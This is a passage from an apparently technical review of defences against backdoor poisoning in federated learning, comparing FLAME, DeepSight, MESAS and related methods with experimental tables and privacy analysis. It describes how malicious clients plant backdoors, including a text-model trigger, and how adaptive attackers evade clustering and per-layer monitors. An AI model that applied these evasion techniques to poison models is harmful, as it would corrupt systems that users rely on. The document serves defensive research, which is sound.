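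Nguyen and colleagues also varied the clipping bound on the traffic data. A fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to 0%. A fixed bound of 10 kept the model usable but let the attack succeed every time when at least 35% of a malicious client's data was poisoned. Honest updates get shorter as training goes on, so a fixed bound that suits one stage will be too loose or too tight at another. The median update length shrinks along with the honest updates, and using it as the bound kept the attack success rate at 0% and accuracy high.

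To test whether these adjustments matter, FLAME compared its defence with a simpler version that used K-means as the filter, a fixed clipping bound of 1.0 and noise with a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the simpler version left an attack success rate of 51.9% and a main-task accuracy of 60.2%, compared with 0% and 89.9% for FLAME. So having a filter, a clipping bound and noise isn't enough by itself. Because the simpler version differs in all three parts, the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. K-means is a likely candidate, since Auror, an earlier defence based on it, didn't stop the attack on any of the three datasets.

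### When the filter keeps the attackers

The filter depends on a gap between honest and malicious models. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model-alignment attack, in which each malicious client poisons a different random share of its data, from 5% to 20%. The most lightly poisoned models then resemble honest ones, and the more heavily poisoned models resemble the lightly poisoned ones, so no clear gap separates the attackers from the honest clients. The test again used device traffic, with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious.

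| Defence | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy | Kept models that were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 100% | 92.0% | 33.0% |
| Full FLAME | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |

In the filter-only run, none of the models the filter excluded was malicious, so it must have kept all 80 malicious models and removed roughly 80 of the 120 honest ones. Filtering therefore raised the malicious share of the round from 40% to about 67%.

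FLAME withstood this attack because its later layers work without an honest majority among the kept models. The clipping bound is calculated from all 200 clients, and the noise depends only on that bound. Nguyen and colleagues say that updates close to honest ones have little effect, which the noise then averages out. That explanation is incomplete, since the same updates gave the attack a 100% success rate when only the filter was in place. Clipping may have provided much of the protection, but they did not test it separately against this attack.

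A test with non-IID data shows a similar division of labour. Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of each client's CIFAR-10 images that came from a single class from 0% to 100%. When the share was high, the filter no longer recognised the malicious models, but the attack success rate stayed at 0% throughout the range. Main-task accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0% as the share rose from 60% to 100%. They measured this in one round, when the global model had nearly converged, so the results don't show how noise and false exclusions would affect a whole training run with data this uneven.

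Anyone who tests only the clustering filter will therefore underestimate FLAME. Xu and colleagues reported that their attack on federated graph neural networks could bypass FLAME. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Xu's group had implemented the clustering step without clipping or noise, and corrected the statement in a later version.

In other tests, the attackers planted up to eight different backdoors at once or added noise to their models to confuse the clustering, and the attack success rate again stayed at 0%. FLAME failed when more than half of the clients were malicious, as expected, because it assumes that most clients are honest. None of these attackers optimised their updates against all three layers together, and later attackers who adapted more to the defence got past it, including those in Fenaux and colleagues' tests.

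### Comparison with single defences

Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented six other defences and compared them with FLAME under the constrain-and-scale attack. Each cell gives attack success rate, then main-task accuracy. AFA and Auror are filters, and the differential-privacy baseline clips updates and adds noise without clustering. Predicting the next word in Reddit posts is hard, so accuracy on that task is low even without an attack (22.7%).

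| Defence | Reddit posts | CIFAR-10 | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 22.6% | 81.9% / 89.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Krum | 100% / 9.6% | 100% / 56.7% | 100% / 84.0% |
| FoolsGold | 0% / 22.5% | 100% / 52.3% | 100% / 99.2% |
| Auror | 100% / 22.5% | 100% / 26.1% | 100% / 96.6% |
| AFA | 100% / 22.4% | 0% / 91.7% | 100% / 87.4% |
| Differential-privacy baseline | 14.0% / 18.9% | 0% / 78.9% | 14.8% / 82.3% |
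| Coordinate-wise median | 0% / 22.0% | 0% / 50.1% | 0% / 87.7% |
| FLAME | 0% / 22.3% | 0% / 91.9% | 0% / 99.8% |

FoolsGold did about as well as FLAME on Reddit posts, where honest clients differ a lot, and AFA did about as well on CIFAR-10, where each client held a random set of images. Each of them failed completely on the other dataset. FLAME worked on all three datasets, which matters because a server can't inspect its clients' data to decide which defence's assumptions fit. The median also stopped every backdoor, but it greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the device traffic dataset.

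Krum, FoolsGold and Auror raised the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 81.9% to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues say this happened because the filters removed many honest updates and too few malicious ones, which increased the attackers' share of the remaining updates.

Against other attacks on CIFAR-10, FLAME reduced the success rate from 93.8% to 3.2% for a distributed attack, from 56.1% to 0.5% for projected gradient descent and from 42.8% to 4.0% for an edge-case attack. Accuracy fell by about four points in the projected gradient descent test and by five in the edge-case test.

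### From differential privacy to "backdoor-free"

Experiments can cover only the attacks that somebody tried. Nguyen and colleagues therefore offer a theorem that ties the amount of noise to differential privacy. A randomised training procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one element and any set $\mathcal{S}$ of possible results,

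$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_1) \in \mathcal{S}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_2) \in \mathcal{S}] + \delta.$$

To apply this to backdoors, let $D_1$ be a poisoned dataset, $D_2$ its clean counterpart and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of models that contain the backdoor. Suppose clean training produces such a model with probability 1%, and take $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$. Poisoned training then does so with probability at most 2.8%. That inference is sound, and experiments also supported the idea. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, trained models centrally with this kind of noise and found backdoor success rates below 0.5% in every case they tried.

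FLAME presents a theorem that a differentially private model with clipping bound $S_t$ is "backdoor-free" if the server adds noise with $\sigma = \lambda S_t$. The theorem sets no upper limit on $\varepsilon$, and a larger $\varepsilon$ means less noise, so read literally it would hold however little noise the server added.

The limit matters because the experiments used very large values of $\varepsilon$: 395 for device traffic, 3,705 for images and 4,191 for text. Even $e^{395}$ has 172 digits. With a factor that large, the inequality holds even if poisoned training produces a backdoored model every time, unless clean training would do so with a probability of less than one in $10^{171}$.

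The noise is also too small for the stated values of $\varepsilon$. The formula for $\lambda$ comes from a proof that assumes $\varepsilon \le 1$. In *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed that for $\delta = 0.001$ the formula fails to give the promised privacy when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 7.47. They also listed a dozen papers that had used it or an older variant outside its valid range. The published values of $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ imply that FLAME's $\delta$ was roughly between 0.0002 and 0.0013, so its $\varepsilon$ was about 50 to 500 times the limit.

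Zhao and colleagues also proved that Gaussian noise can achieve $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy only if

$$\sigma > \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}},$$

for $\delta$ up to 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.01. Here $\Delta$ is the sensitivity, the most that changing one element of the dataset can move the result. If we accept $S_t$ as the sensitivity, $\varepsilon = 395$ requires noise of more than $0.036\,S_t$, and FLAME adds $0.01\,S_t$. For images it adds less than a tenth of the minimum. Turning the inequality round, the noise FLAME used corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ above 5,000 for device traffic and above 500,000 for images and text.

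### The median length in place of the sensitivity

The server can't calculate the true sensitivity because it has no access to the data. Nguyen and colleagues start from the idea of adding noise to each local model in proportion to that model's sensitivity $\Delta_i$, and show that this is equivalent to adding combined noise to the average. They then make the substitution

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta_i^2 \approx S_t^2.$$

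If every $\Delta_i$ equalled $S_t$, the left side would be $S_t^2/n$. With 100 clients, the substitution therefore makes $\sigma$ ten times larger than the derivation requires, so the error does not weaken the protection.

A bigger problem is the assumption, which Nguyen and colleagues call a hypothesis, that the sensitivity $\Delta_i$ is close to the length of an update. The length is how far the client moved the model with the data it had, while sensitivity is about how much the update would change if the data were different. A client can send a short update even if a small change to its dataset would have produced a very different one.

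Clipping can bound sensitivity, but FLAME's other layers interfere with that bound. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard method, in which the server clips every update to a fixed length $S$, sums them, adds noise and divides by the number of clients. One client can therefore change the sum by at most $S$. In FLAME, one client can also change the median and the shape of the clusters, and so affect which other clients' updates enter the average. In an unlucky round, changing a single update might replace a large part of the kept set, and FLAME's proof does not bound this effect.

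Suppose we drop the filter and fix the clipping bound. Adding noise of $0.01\,S$ to the average of 100 updates is the same as adding noise of $S$ to their sum. For one client in one round, this noise gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 3 at $\delta = 0.001$, which is a modest guarantee. For 40 malicious clients acting together, $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed 800. By Zhao and colleagues' composition rule, 100 rounds give only as much protection as one round with a tenth of the noise.

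A second theorem in the FLAME paper is meant to show why the filter and clipping reduce the noise needed. It states that backdoored models with an unusual angle or length have high sensitivity, so removing or shortening them lowers the sensitivity of what remains. The proof covers only linear models, whose output is

$$f(w;x) = w \cdot x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the input. Changing $\|w\|$ or $\theta$ changes the output, as the formula makes plain. But sensitivity, as the same paper defines it, compares the results of training on two datasets, and can't be read off one finished model. For neural networks Nguyen and colleagues rely on the layer test with device traffic, and they describe a proof for such networks as an open problem even in centralised training.

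### Guarantees that differential privacy does give

A guarantee doesn't have to depend on the type of model. Xie and colleagues assume that the whole training process is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private with respect to clients, so that the "element" which may change is everything a client contributes. Let $F_A$ be the average confidence in the most likely class for some input, and $F_B$ the average confidence in the runner-up, both for clean training. They prove that fewer than

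$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

malicious clients can't change the predicted class. The input may contain a trigger, so this is protection against a backdoor, and it holds whatever method the attacker uses.

Suppose a clean model gives a stop sign with a sticker on it an average confidence of 0.9 for "stop sign" and 0.05 for the next most likely label. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.001$, $K$ is 2.9, so two malicious clients can't change the answer. With $\varepsilon = 395$, $K$ is 0.004, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one malicious client.

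A very small $\varepsilon$ doesn't solve the problem, because heavy noise makes the model less confident and brings $F_A$ and $F_B$ closer together. In experiments on images and tweets, Xie and colleagues found that the most predictions could be certified at a moderate privacy level, and that the model could tolerate fewer attackers when the data was more uneven. The guarantee also applies to the prediction averaged over the randomness of training, which a server that trains and deploys one model doesn't measure.

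A weaker guarantee extends a result for centralised training from *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019). It limits how far an attacker can reduce the model's loss on the backdoor task. If that loss is $J$ after clean training, then with $k$ malicious clients it is at least about $e^{-k\varepsilon}J$, minus a term that depends on $\delta$. For two attackers and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, at least about 37% of the loss remains, before subtracting the $\delta$ term. This bound makes the backdoor less reliable but doesn't rule it out, and for $\varepsilon = 395$ it is practically zero.

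More recent work certifies robustness to the trigger and the poisoned data together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) adds randomness both during training and when the model classifies an input, then combines the two privacy analyses into one certificate. For a given input, the certificate holds as long as the attacker changes no more than a set number of training examples and the trigger changes the input by no more than a set distance. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with centralised training. A malicious client in federated learning isn't limited to a set number of changed examples, so a certificate based on that number wouldn't cover such a client without further work.

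## Several measurements of each update: DeepSight and MESAS

FLAME's filter excludes models that point in an unusual direction, whether the cause is a backdoor or an honest client's unusual data. DeepSight and MESAS measure each model in several ways to tell these causes apart. In DeepSight, the server estimates what kind of data each client trained on, uses that estimate to filter the updates, and clips those that pass. MESAS only filters, but it takes six measurements of every layer, on the theory that an attacker who makes one measurement look normal will disturb another.

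### Estimating what a client trained on

*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) relies on a trade-off that the attacker faces. A client that trains heavily on backdoor examples learns a strong backdoor, but its training data becomes one-sided, which DeepSight's filter is designed to detect. If the client uses only a few such examples, it learns a weak backdoor that the honest updates will outweigh unless the attacker scales up the client's update. DeepSight clips updates to limit this scaling.

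One backdoor makes a text model complete "pasta from astoria tastes" with "delicious". The model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words, but if this sentence makes up half of a client's training data, half of the words the model learns to predict are the same five.

This leaves traces in the output layer, which has one neuron for each possible answer. Training changes a neuron most when its answer is frequent in the data. For each neuron $i$, the server adds up the changes to its weights $w_{ih}$ and its bias $b_i$ (a constant in the neuron's score), then turns the totals into shares:

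$$E_i = |\Delta b_i| + \sum_h |\Delta w_{ih}|, \qquad C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}.$$

Multiplying an update by ten multiplies every $E_i$ by ten and leaves the shares $C_i$ unchanged, so scaling can't hide the pattern.

The server then counts the answers whose share exceeds a fraction $\max(0.01, 1/P)$ of the largest share, where $P$ is the number of possible answers. It flags a model as suspicious if this count is no more than half the median count. Suppose there are ten possible answers and an honest client's totals $E_i$ are 4, 5, 3, 6, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Because the shares are computed from squared totals, an answer counts if its total exceeds $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32%, of the largest total, so all ten count. If a malicious client has a total of 12 for its target answer and at most 3 for each of the others, only the target answer counts. If the median count is ten, the server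 flags that client's model.

The client whose user types in Welsh would probably pass this test, because unusual text still contains many different words. An honest client whose data covers only one or two answers might fail it. The filter is therefore more likely to flag clients with narrow data than clients whose data is unusual but varied.

### Merging several clusterings into one verdict

The count can misclassify a single model, so the server also groups models that seem to come from similar training data and accepts or rejects each group as a whole. It groups them by the shares $C_i$, by the cosine distance between their changes to the output-layer biases, and by their responses to random inputs.

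The last of these requires no real data. The server feeds 20,000 random inputs $s_m$ to the local model $W$ and the global model $G$, and averages the ratio of their predicted probabilities for each answer:

$$\text{DDif}_i = \frac{1}{20{,}000}\sum_{m=1}^{20{,}000} \frac{f(s_m; W)_i}{f(s_m; G)_i}.$$

Training a model on many examples with the same answer makes it more likely to give that answer, even on meaningless inputs. If the global model gives "delicious" a probability of 0.002 and the local model gives it 0.006, the ratio is 3. Clients with similar data should have similar ratios. Rieger and colleagues call these ratios division differences, and the server calculates them three times with different random inputs.

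HDBSCAN then clusters the models five times, once by shares, once by cosine distance and once for each set of random inputs. In each clustering, two models have distance 0 if they are in the same cluster and 1 if they are not. The server averages the three distances from the random inputs, averages the result with the other two distances, and runs HDBSCAN again on these final distances. Suppose two models share a cluster by cosine distance and in two of the three random-input clusterings, but not by shares. Their final distance is $(0 + \tfrac{1}{3} + 1)/3 \approx 0.44$. An attacker who fools one kind of measurement can change the final distance by at most $\tfrac{1}{3}$.

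The server accepts a cluster if it has flagged fewer than a third of the models in it, and otherwise excludes the whole cluster. Rieger and colleagues set the limit below a half because they expect the count to miss malicious models more often than it flags honest ones. A cluster of 14 models with four flagged would pass, even if all four were malicious.

DeepSight can accept several clusters, whereas FLAME and RFLBAT must choose one. Groups of honest clients with different data can therefore all pass, and in a round with no attacker the server can accept everyone.

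DeepSight clips updates after filtering because the filter is only good at finding strongly trained backdoors. Without clipping, an attacker could train on a few poisoned examples to pass the filter, then scale the update up to make the weak backdoor effective. DeepSight uses the same median bound as FLAME but adds no noise. In the last round, the server averages each cluster separately, including the excluded ones, and sends each client the model from its own cluster. If the clustering has separated attackers from honest clients, a backdoor from that round reaches only clients that the attacker already controls.

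### DeepSight's results and ablation

Rieger and colleagues tested DeepSight on predicting the next word in Reddit posts, where 10 of 100 clients were malicious, and on detecting unusual traffic from household devices, where 25% of clients were malicious. They compared it with FLGuard, which seems to be an early version of FLAME.

| Defence | Attack success, text | Accuracy, text | Precision, text | Attack success, traffic | Accuracy, traffic | Precision, traffic |
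|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 22.4% | – | 100% | 100% | – |
| FoolsGold | 0% | 22.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 32.7% |
| FLGuard | 0% | 21.7% | 20.4% | 0% | 100% | 59.5% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 22.6% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

DeepSight and FLGuard stopped the same attacks, but DeepSight excluded far fewer honest clients. On Reddit posts, DeepSight excluded only the ten attackers. FLGuard also excluded all ten, but its precision was 20.4%, so it must have excluded about 49 models, 39 of them honest. That leaves 51 of the 100 models in the round, the smallest cluster that FLAME's rule allows.

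The ablation used traffic from nine types of device. The backdoor made the model accept traffic from one or more phases of the Mirai malware. Including more phases makes the attacker's training data more varied. The table gives the attack success rate after ten rounds.

| Defence | 1 phase | 2 phases | 3 phases | 4 phases | 13 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.3% | 48.2% | 41.7% | 43.9% |
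| Clipping only | 87.5% | 56.2% | 31.2% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| Filter only | 0% | 7.4% | 41.5% | 30.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The filter stops simple backdoors and clipping weakens complex ones, as expected from the dilemma. Together they also lower the success rate much more than their separate results suggest. With three phases, clipping alone leaves 65% of the original success rate and the filter alone leaves 86%. If these reductions multiplied, the combination would leave a success rate of about 27%, but the actual rate was 0.6%.

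The filter may have removed some of the attackers and left too few for the backdoor to survive clipping. Or each layer may have worked on different devices. If the filter stops an attack on five devices and clipping stops it on the other four, each looks mediocre on average, but together they stop it on all nine. The table averages over the devices, so we can't use it to tell these explanations apart. Either way, this is some of the clearest evidence that two layers can do better than the best single layer.

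Rieger and colleagues also varied how much of each malicious client's data was poisoned. The filter missed all 25 attackers at 5% and six at 8% and 10%, but the attack success rate stayed at 0%. They attribute this to clipping. The honest majority may also have helped, since a lightly poisoned model has little effect on the average even without clipping.

### Attacks on DeepSight's measurements

Most of DeepSight's measurements come from the output layer. The count depends on the shares $C_i$, and the cosine distances use the same layer's biases. Only the responses to random inputs also depend directly on the earlier layers. An attack that leaves the output layer looking normal could therefore get past several measurements at once, so they are likely to miss the same attacks.

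Rieger and colleagues tried such an attack by keeping the output layer fixed while a malicious client trained on device traffic. Even with 90% poisoned data and up to 100,000 passes over it, the client's own model did not learn the backdoor. They conclude that it is much harder to teach a network a specific task without changing its output layer. In another test, the attacker trained its model to imitate honest models' responses to random inputs. This evaded the measurement of those responses, but the other measurements still exposed the attack.

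Later results for a different network cast doubt on the conclusion about the output layer. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, gave malicious models an output layer taken from honest training and put the backdoor in the other layers. On CIFAR-10, the malicious clients' own models reached an average attack success rate of 93.3%, compared with 93.2% without this restriction. They used ResNet-18, a deep image classifier, whereas the traffic model had only two recurrent layers before its output layer. A deeper network probably gives an attacker more room to put the backdoor outside the output layer.

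Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that DeepSight is vulnerable to the same attack, but they didn't test this claim. A backdoor in the earlier layers might still show in the responses to random inputs, and clipping would still apply.

### MESAS: six measurements of every layer

MESAS, short for Metric-Cascades, is Krauß and Dmitrienko's defence. The server takes six measurements of each local model and repeats them for each layer.

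| Name | What it measures |
|---|---|
| COS | Cosine distance between the local and global models |
| EUCL | Length of the update |
| COUNT | Number of weights that increased |
| VAR | Variance of the local model's weights |
| MIN | Smallest change to any weight that changed |
| MAX | Largest change to any weight |

Two models can match on some of these measurements and differ on others. If the global model is (3, 0), the local models (3, 1) and (3, −1) have the same COS, EUCL, MIN and MAX. But the first has a COUNT of 1 and a VAR of 1, while the second has a COUNT of 0 and a VAR of 4.

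Measuring each layer separately helps detect the attacker in the earlier example, who shifts only the 50,000 weights of one layer. Both EUCL and COUNT may reveal this attack. If honest changes are centred on zero, an honest update increases about 25,000 of the layer's weights, whereas an attacker who shifts them all upwards increases about 49,900. If the attacker shifts half up and half down, COUNT stays near 25,000 and only the other measurements can reveal the change.

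The server then analyses the clients' values for each measurement in four steps:

1. It finds the median and lists how far each value lies from it, with one list for values above the median and one for those below.
2. It tests whether the two lists have the same mean (a t-test), the same variance (Levene's test) and the same distribution (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test). It also checks for values more than three standard deviations from the mean.
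3. If any test gives a significant result, it splits the values into two clusters and marks the clients in the smaller one as malicious.
4. After going through all the measurements, it excludes the marked clients and starts again with the rest, until no test gives a significant result.

Suppose 11 honest clients have update lengths spread evenly from 0.95 to 1.05, and nine malicious clients have lengths around 1.5. The median is 1.045. Values below it lie 0.05 away on average and values above it lie 0.41 away, so the t-test gives a clearly significant result. The clustering then separates the nine malicious clients from the 11 honest ones. If the malicious values had been split evenly between the two sides of the median, the two lists of distances would have been similar, and only the three-standard-deviation check could have flagged a problem.

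Repeating the process lets the server remove different attacks in turn, for example one that shows in MAX and then one that shows in COS. But as with any sequence of filters, if the first pass excludes too many honest clients, attackers can be in the majority for the next.

### The main experiment

Krauß and Dmitrienko's main setting has 20 clients, nine of them malicious, training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each client has 2,560 images, divided equally among the ten classes, and each malicious client poisons 10% of its data using a small coloured square as the trigger. The global model has already been trained for 50 rounds without an attack, and the table shows the result of one round with the attack.

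| Updates averaged or defence used | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest clients only | 1.85% | 63.57% |
| Malicious clients only | 83.00% | 64.92% |
| All clients, no defence | 42.94% | 63.81% |
| Clipping | 42.81% | 63.80% |
| Clipping and noise | 60.66% | 50.78% |
| Clustering filter alone | 74.62% | 65.06% |
| FLAME | 79.17% | 60.96% |
| FoolsGold | 1.85% | 63.57% |
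| MESAS | 1.85% | 63.57% |

MESAS and FoolsGold produced the same figures as averaging the honest clients alone, so both seem to have removed all nine attackers without losing an honest client. FoolsGold measures only the direction of each client's output-layer updates, added up over past rounds, and looks for clients whose directions are similar. The six measurements of MESAS had no advantage here over the best single measurement.

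The clustering filter and FLAME did worse than no defence. Krauß and Dmitrienko report that the filter classified only 10% of clients correctly. It kept all nine malicious clients and excluded 81% of the honest ones (nine of 11). This left nine malicious updates and two honest ones in the average, raising the malicious share from 45% to 82%. An average of malicious updates alone gives an attack success rate of 83%, so 74.62% is about what we would expect.

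The attackers all train for the same backdoor, so their models may well lie closer together than those of the honest clients. If they do, a filter that requires a majority cluster starts with the nine malicious models, adds the two nearest honest ones and stops at 11. FLAME's filter uses the same distances and minimum cluster size, so it probably selected much the same models.

### Why the FLAME figures disagree

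Nguyen and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0% for FLAME on CIFAR-10. The later comparison by Obioma and colleagues also contradicts the ranking in the MESAS paper, where FoolsGold was perfect and FLAME harmful. With IID data on CIFAR-10 and a fixed trigger, Obioma and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 94.35% with no defence, 76.38% with FoolsGold and 12.47% with FLAME.

Several differences in the set-up could explain this. The MESAS test has exactly as many honest clients as FLAME needs for a cluster, so if even one honest model lies apart from the rest, no cluster of the required size can consist only of honest models. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, FLAME could still form an all-honest cluster if many honest models lay apart.

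FLAME's clipping also had little effect, because the attack hardly changes the length of updates. Clipping alone lowered the attack's success rate only from 42.94% to 42.81%. The noise may even have helped the attacker. In the separate test of clipping and noise, which used a different noise level, attack success rose by almost 18 percentage points and main-task accuracy fell by 13.

Krauß and Dmitrienko used the noise setting of 0.001 that Nguyen and colleagues recommend. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so if they applied FLAME's formula, the noise vector was about 3.3 times as long as the median update, roughly twice the ratio in FLAME's own CIFAR-10 tests. In a separate 100-round run, they found that FLAME's noise stopped the model from training by round five. This suggests that the setting did not suit this network or that the implementations differed.

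The measurements also cover different periods. Krauß and Dmitrienko measured the effect of one round, while the attackers in Obioma and colleagues' test had 100 rounds to poison the model. FoolsGold adds up updates over time, so the two tests give it different information. No experiment varies these conditions one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is still unclear. The 79.17% figure is good evidence that FLAME can fail when attackers make up nearly half of a small round, but weaker evidence about how FLAME performs in general.

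### What happened when the attacker adapted

Krauß and Dmitrienko count an attack as successful only if its success rate exceeds 60%, so their attacker had to do better than 42.94%. The attacker knows the defence and can train an honest model on its own data to learn what normal measurements look like. It can then penalise unusual values of several measurements during training, balancing the penalties so that none dominates, and keep part of the model at honest values.

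| Attack | No defence | FoolsGold | FLAME | MESAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 42.94% | 1.85% | 79.17% | 1.85% |
| 30% of malicious clients' data poisoned | 61.96% | 1.85% | 88.44% | 1.95% |
| The same, with an honest-looking output layer | 63.54% | 63.54% | 88.80% | 1.95% |
| Main setting, with honest-looking distance from the global model | 83.74% | 1.85% | 84.53% | 1.85% |

The attack in the third row targets FoolsGold, which measures only the output layer. Attack success and main-task accuracy were the same with FoolsGold as with no defence, so FoolsGold seems to have treated every client equally. MESAS still detected the attackers because it measures the other layers too.

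With 30% poisoned data, MESAS made one mistake. It probably excluded an honest client, because main-task accuracy was the same 63.36% under several different attacks, which would be unlikely if a malicious update had entered the average.

But the attack in the third row targets FoolsGold and the one in the fourth was designed for Krum, so neither shows how well MESAS resists an attacker who adapts to it. For attacks on MESAS itself, Krauß and Dmitrienko describe the outcome in words. Their attacker made COS, EUCL, MIN and MAX look normal together, but then VAR and COUNT revealed the attack. In a few experiments the attacker also adapted VAR, which greatly reduced main-task accuracy, but it never managed to adapt COUNT as well. They also tried an established method for balancing several objectives, but it produced models that did not work.

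### Do the measurements constrain each other?

Krauß and Dmitrienko expected this result because changing one measurement can affect another. Changing an update's length also changes the angle between the local and global models. With a global model of (10, 0), tripling the update (0, 1) increases that angle from about 6 to 17 degrees. An attacker who corrects COS may still have moved the model in a different direction at the same angle, which can show in COUNT. If the attacker hides the backdoor in the spread of the weights, VAR should change. If the attacker then corrects VAR with a few extreme weights, those should show in MIN or MAX.

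Some of the measurements are also hard to control through ordinary training. COUNT depends only on whether each weight rose or fell, so a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't affect it, and training gets no signal about which way to move. MAX depends only on the largest change to any one weight, and if training reduces that change, the second largest takes its place. Krauß and Dmitrienko acknowledge that an attacker can correct such outliers after training.

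These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't rule out a backdoored update with six normal measurements. The attacker can choose every weight in a layer of 50,000, and MESAS checks only six summaries of them, so many different updates share the same six values. The lack of a training signal for COUNT hinders one way of searching for a suitable update, but a better search might succeed.

The paper also gives no results with some of the six measurements removed, so we can't tell which are needed. COUNT might provide most of the defence against an adaptive attacker, or a smaller set might work as well as all six against the attacks tested.

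### Other attacks and uneven data

MESAS also kept attack success low against five other kinds of backdoor, though some of these were weak tests. With no defence, an edge-case attack succeeded only 6.6% of the time, and a pattern spread over the whole image only 3.6%. An attack that swapped the labels of one class for another was a more serious test, and MESAS cut its success rate from 49.2% to 0.2%. MESAS also cut a semantic backdoor's success rate from 60% to 0%, but all the figures for that attack are multiples of 20%, so the test may have used as few as five images.

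In a clean-label attack, where the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, MESAS lowered attack success from 38.9% to 3.7%, but it also excluded nine of the 11 honest clients (81%). Krauß and Dmitrienko attribute this to one unusual honest client in a round where almost half of the clients were malicious. Main-task accuracy fell by only about two points because the data were IID, so the two remaining honest clients had data similar to that of the other nine. With non-IID data, the same mistake could deprive the model of information found only in the excluded clients' data.

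The MESAS experiments also included data that differed greatly between clients. A coin flip decided whether a client had any images of a given class, and the amounts were then drawn at random. One client had 2,461 images of one class and 99 of another. Attack success was 77.4% with no defence, 76.0% with FoolsGold, 79.2% with FLAME and 2.4% with MESAS.

MESAS did better than averaging only the honest clients, which would have given 12.7%. It must have excluded some honest clients whose models often gave the attacker's target answer by mistake. Excluding them happened to help here, and main-task accuracy was also higher than with all the honest clients (37.5% compared with 32.5%).

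MESAS did less well in another test with similar data, at an earlier stage of training. Attack success was 41.6% with MESAS, close to the 38.0% for honest clients alone. With FLTrust, which checks updates against 100 trusted images held by the server, attack success was 23.0% and main-task accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 35.1% accuracy for MESAS. When the attackers scaled their updates, MESAS had the lower attack success rate (15.6% compared with 23.0%), but FLTrust still had the higher accuracy.

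As tested, MESAS requires the server to know how uneven its clients' data is, which is hard to tell because the server never sees that data. Krauß and Dmitrienko set the significance level to 0.0001 for IID data, 0.001 when each client had more images of some classes than others, and 0.03 for the random split. They found that the right level seemed to depend only on the type of data, and they list the lack of an automatic way to set it as the main limitation.

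The choice of significance level matters because MESAS runs so many tests. A network with 20 layers gives 126 sets of values, six for each layer and six for the whole model. Three of the tests produce a p-value for each set, so a single pass produces 378 p-values. If all clients were honest and the tests were exact, we would expect 0.04 false alarms per pass at a level of 0.0001, 0.4 at 0.001 and 11 at 0.03. After each false alarm, MESAS splits the clients into two clusters and marks the smaller one as malicious. Several alarms may point to the same few clients, but at 0.03 some false exclusions seem almost inevitable.

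Krauß and Dmitrienko suggest combining MESAS with clipping or noise, as in DeepSight and FLAME. The server could then use stricter significance levels to exclude fewer honest clients, and the clipping or noise would limit the influence of any attackers that got through. They did not test this combination.

The evidence that MESAS resists adaptive attackers therefore comes from its designers. Fenaux and colleagues argue that their attacker could defeat MESAS in the same way that it defeated Multi-Metrics, the filter that merges three distance measures. Their attacker sees the honest clients' updates and can aim for values within the honest range, while Krauß and Dmitrienko's attacker had to estimate that range from its own data. But Fenaux and colleagues did not run their attack against MESAS, whose code was not public.

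## Recovering honest clients that were wrongly excluded: FedDLAD and FedSurrogate

MESAS excluded nine of 11 honest clients in one test, and FLAME's filter sometimes removes dozens from a round of 100. In FedDLAD and FedSurrogate, the server tries to correct such mistakes by readmitting some of the clients it excluded. FedSurrogate also keeps the updates it still classifies as malicious, but replaces the layers most likely to carry a backdoor.

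### What false exclusion costs

The most obvious harm from excluding honest clients is the loss of their data. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in rounds of 20 clients, four of them malicious. FLAME excluded 32% of the honest clients, or about five of 16, which left 11 clients, the smallest cluster its rule allows. A simplified version of Snowball, another clustering filter, excluded 14 of the 16. Its main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.9% with non-IID data, compared with 90.1% for plain averaging. With IID data, where any two clients' data can represent the rest, it still reached 87.1%.

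Wrongful exclusion also affects some honest clients more than others. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) raises this as a fairness concern, because Krum and Multi-Krum tend to reject unfamiliar information from honest clients as well as from attackers. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this happens. A participant whose data come mostly from one class pushes the model towards that class, much as a backdoor with that target would.

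False exclusions also raise the malicious share among the clients that remain, as happened with FLAME's filter.

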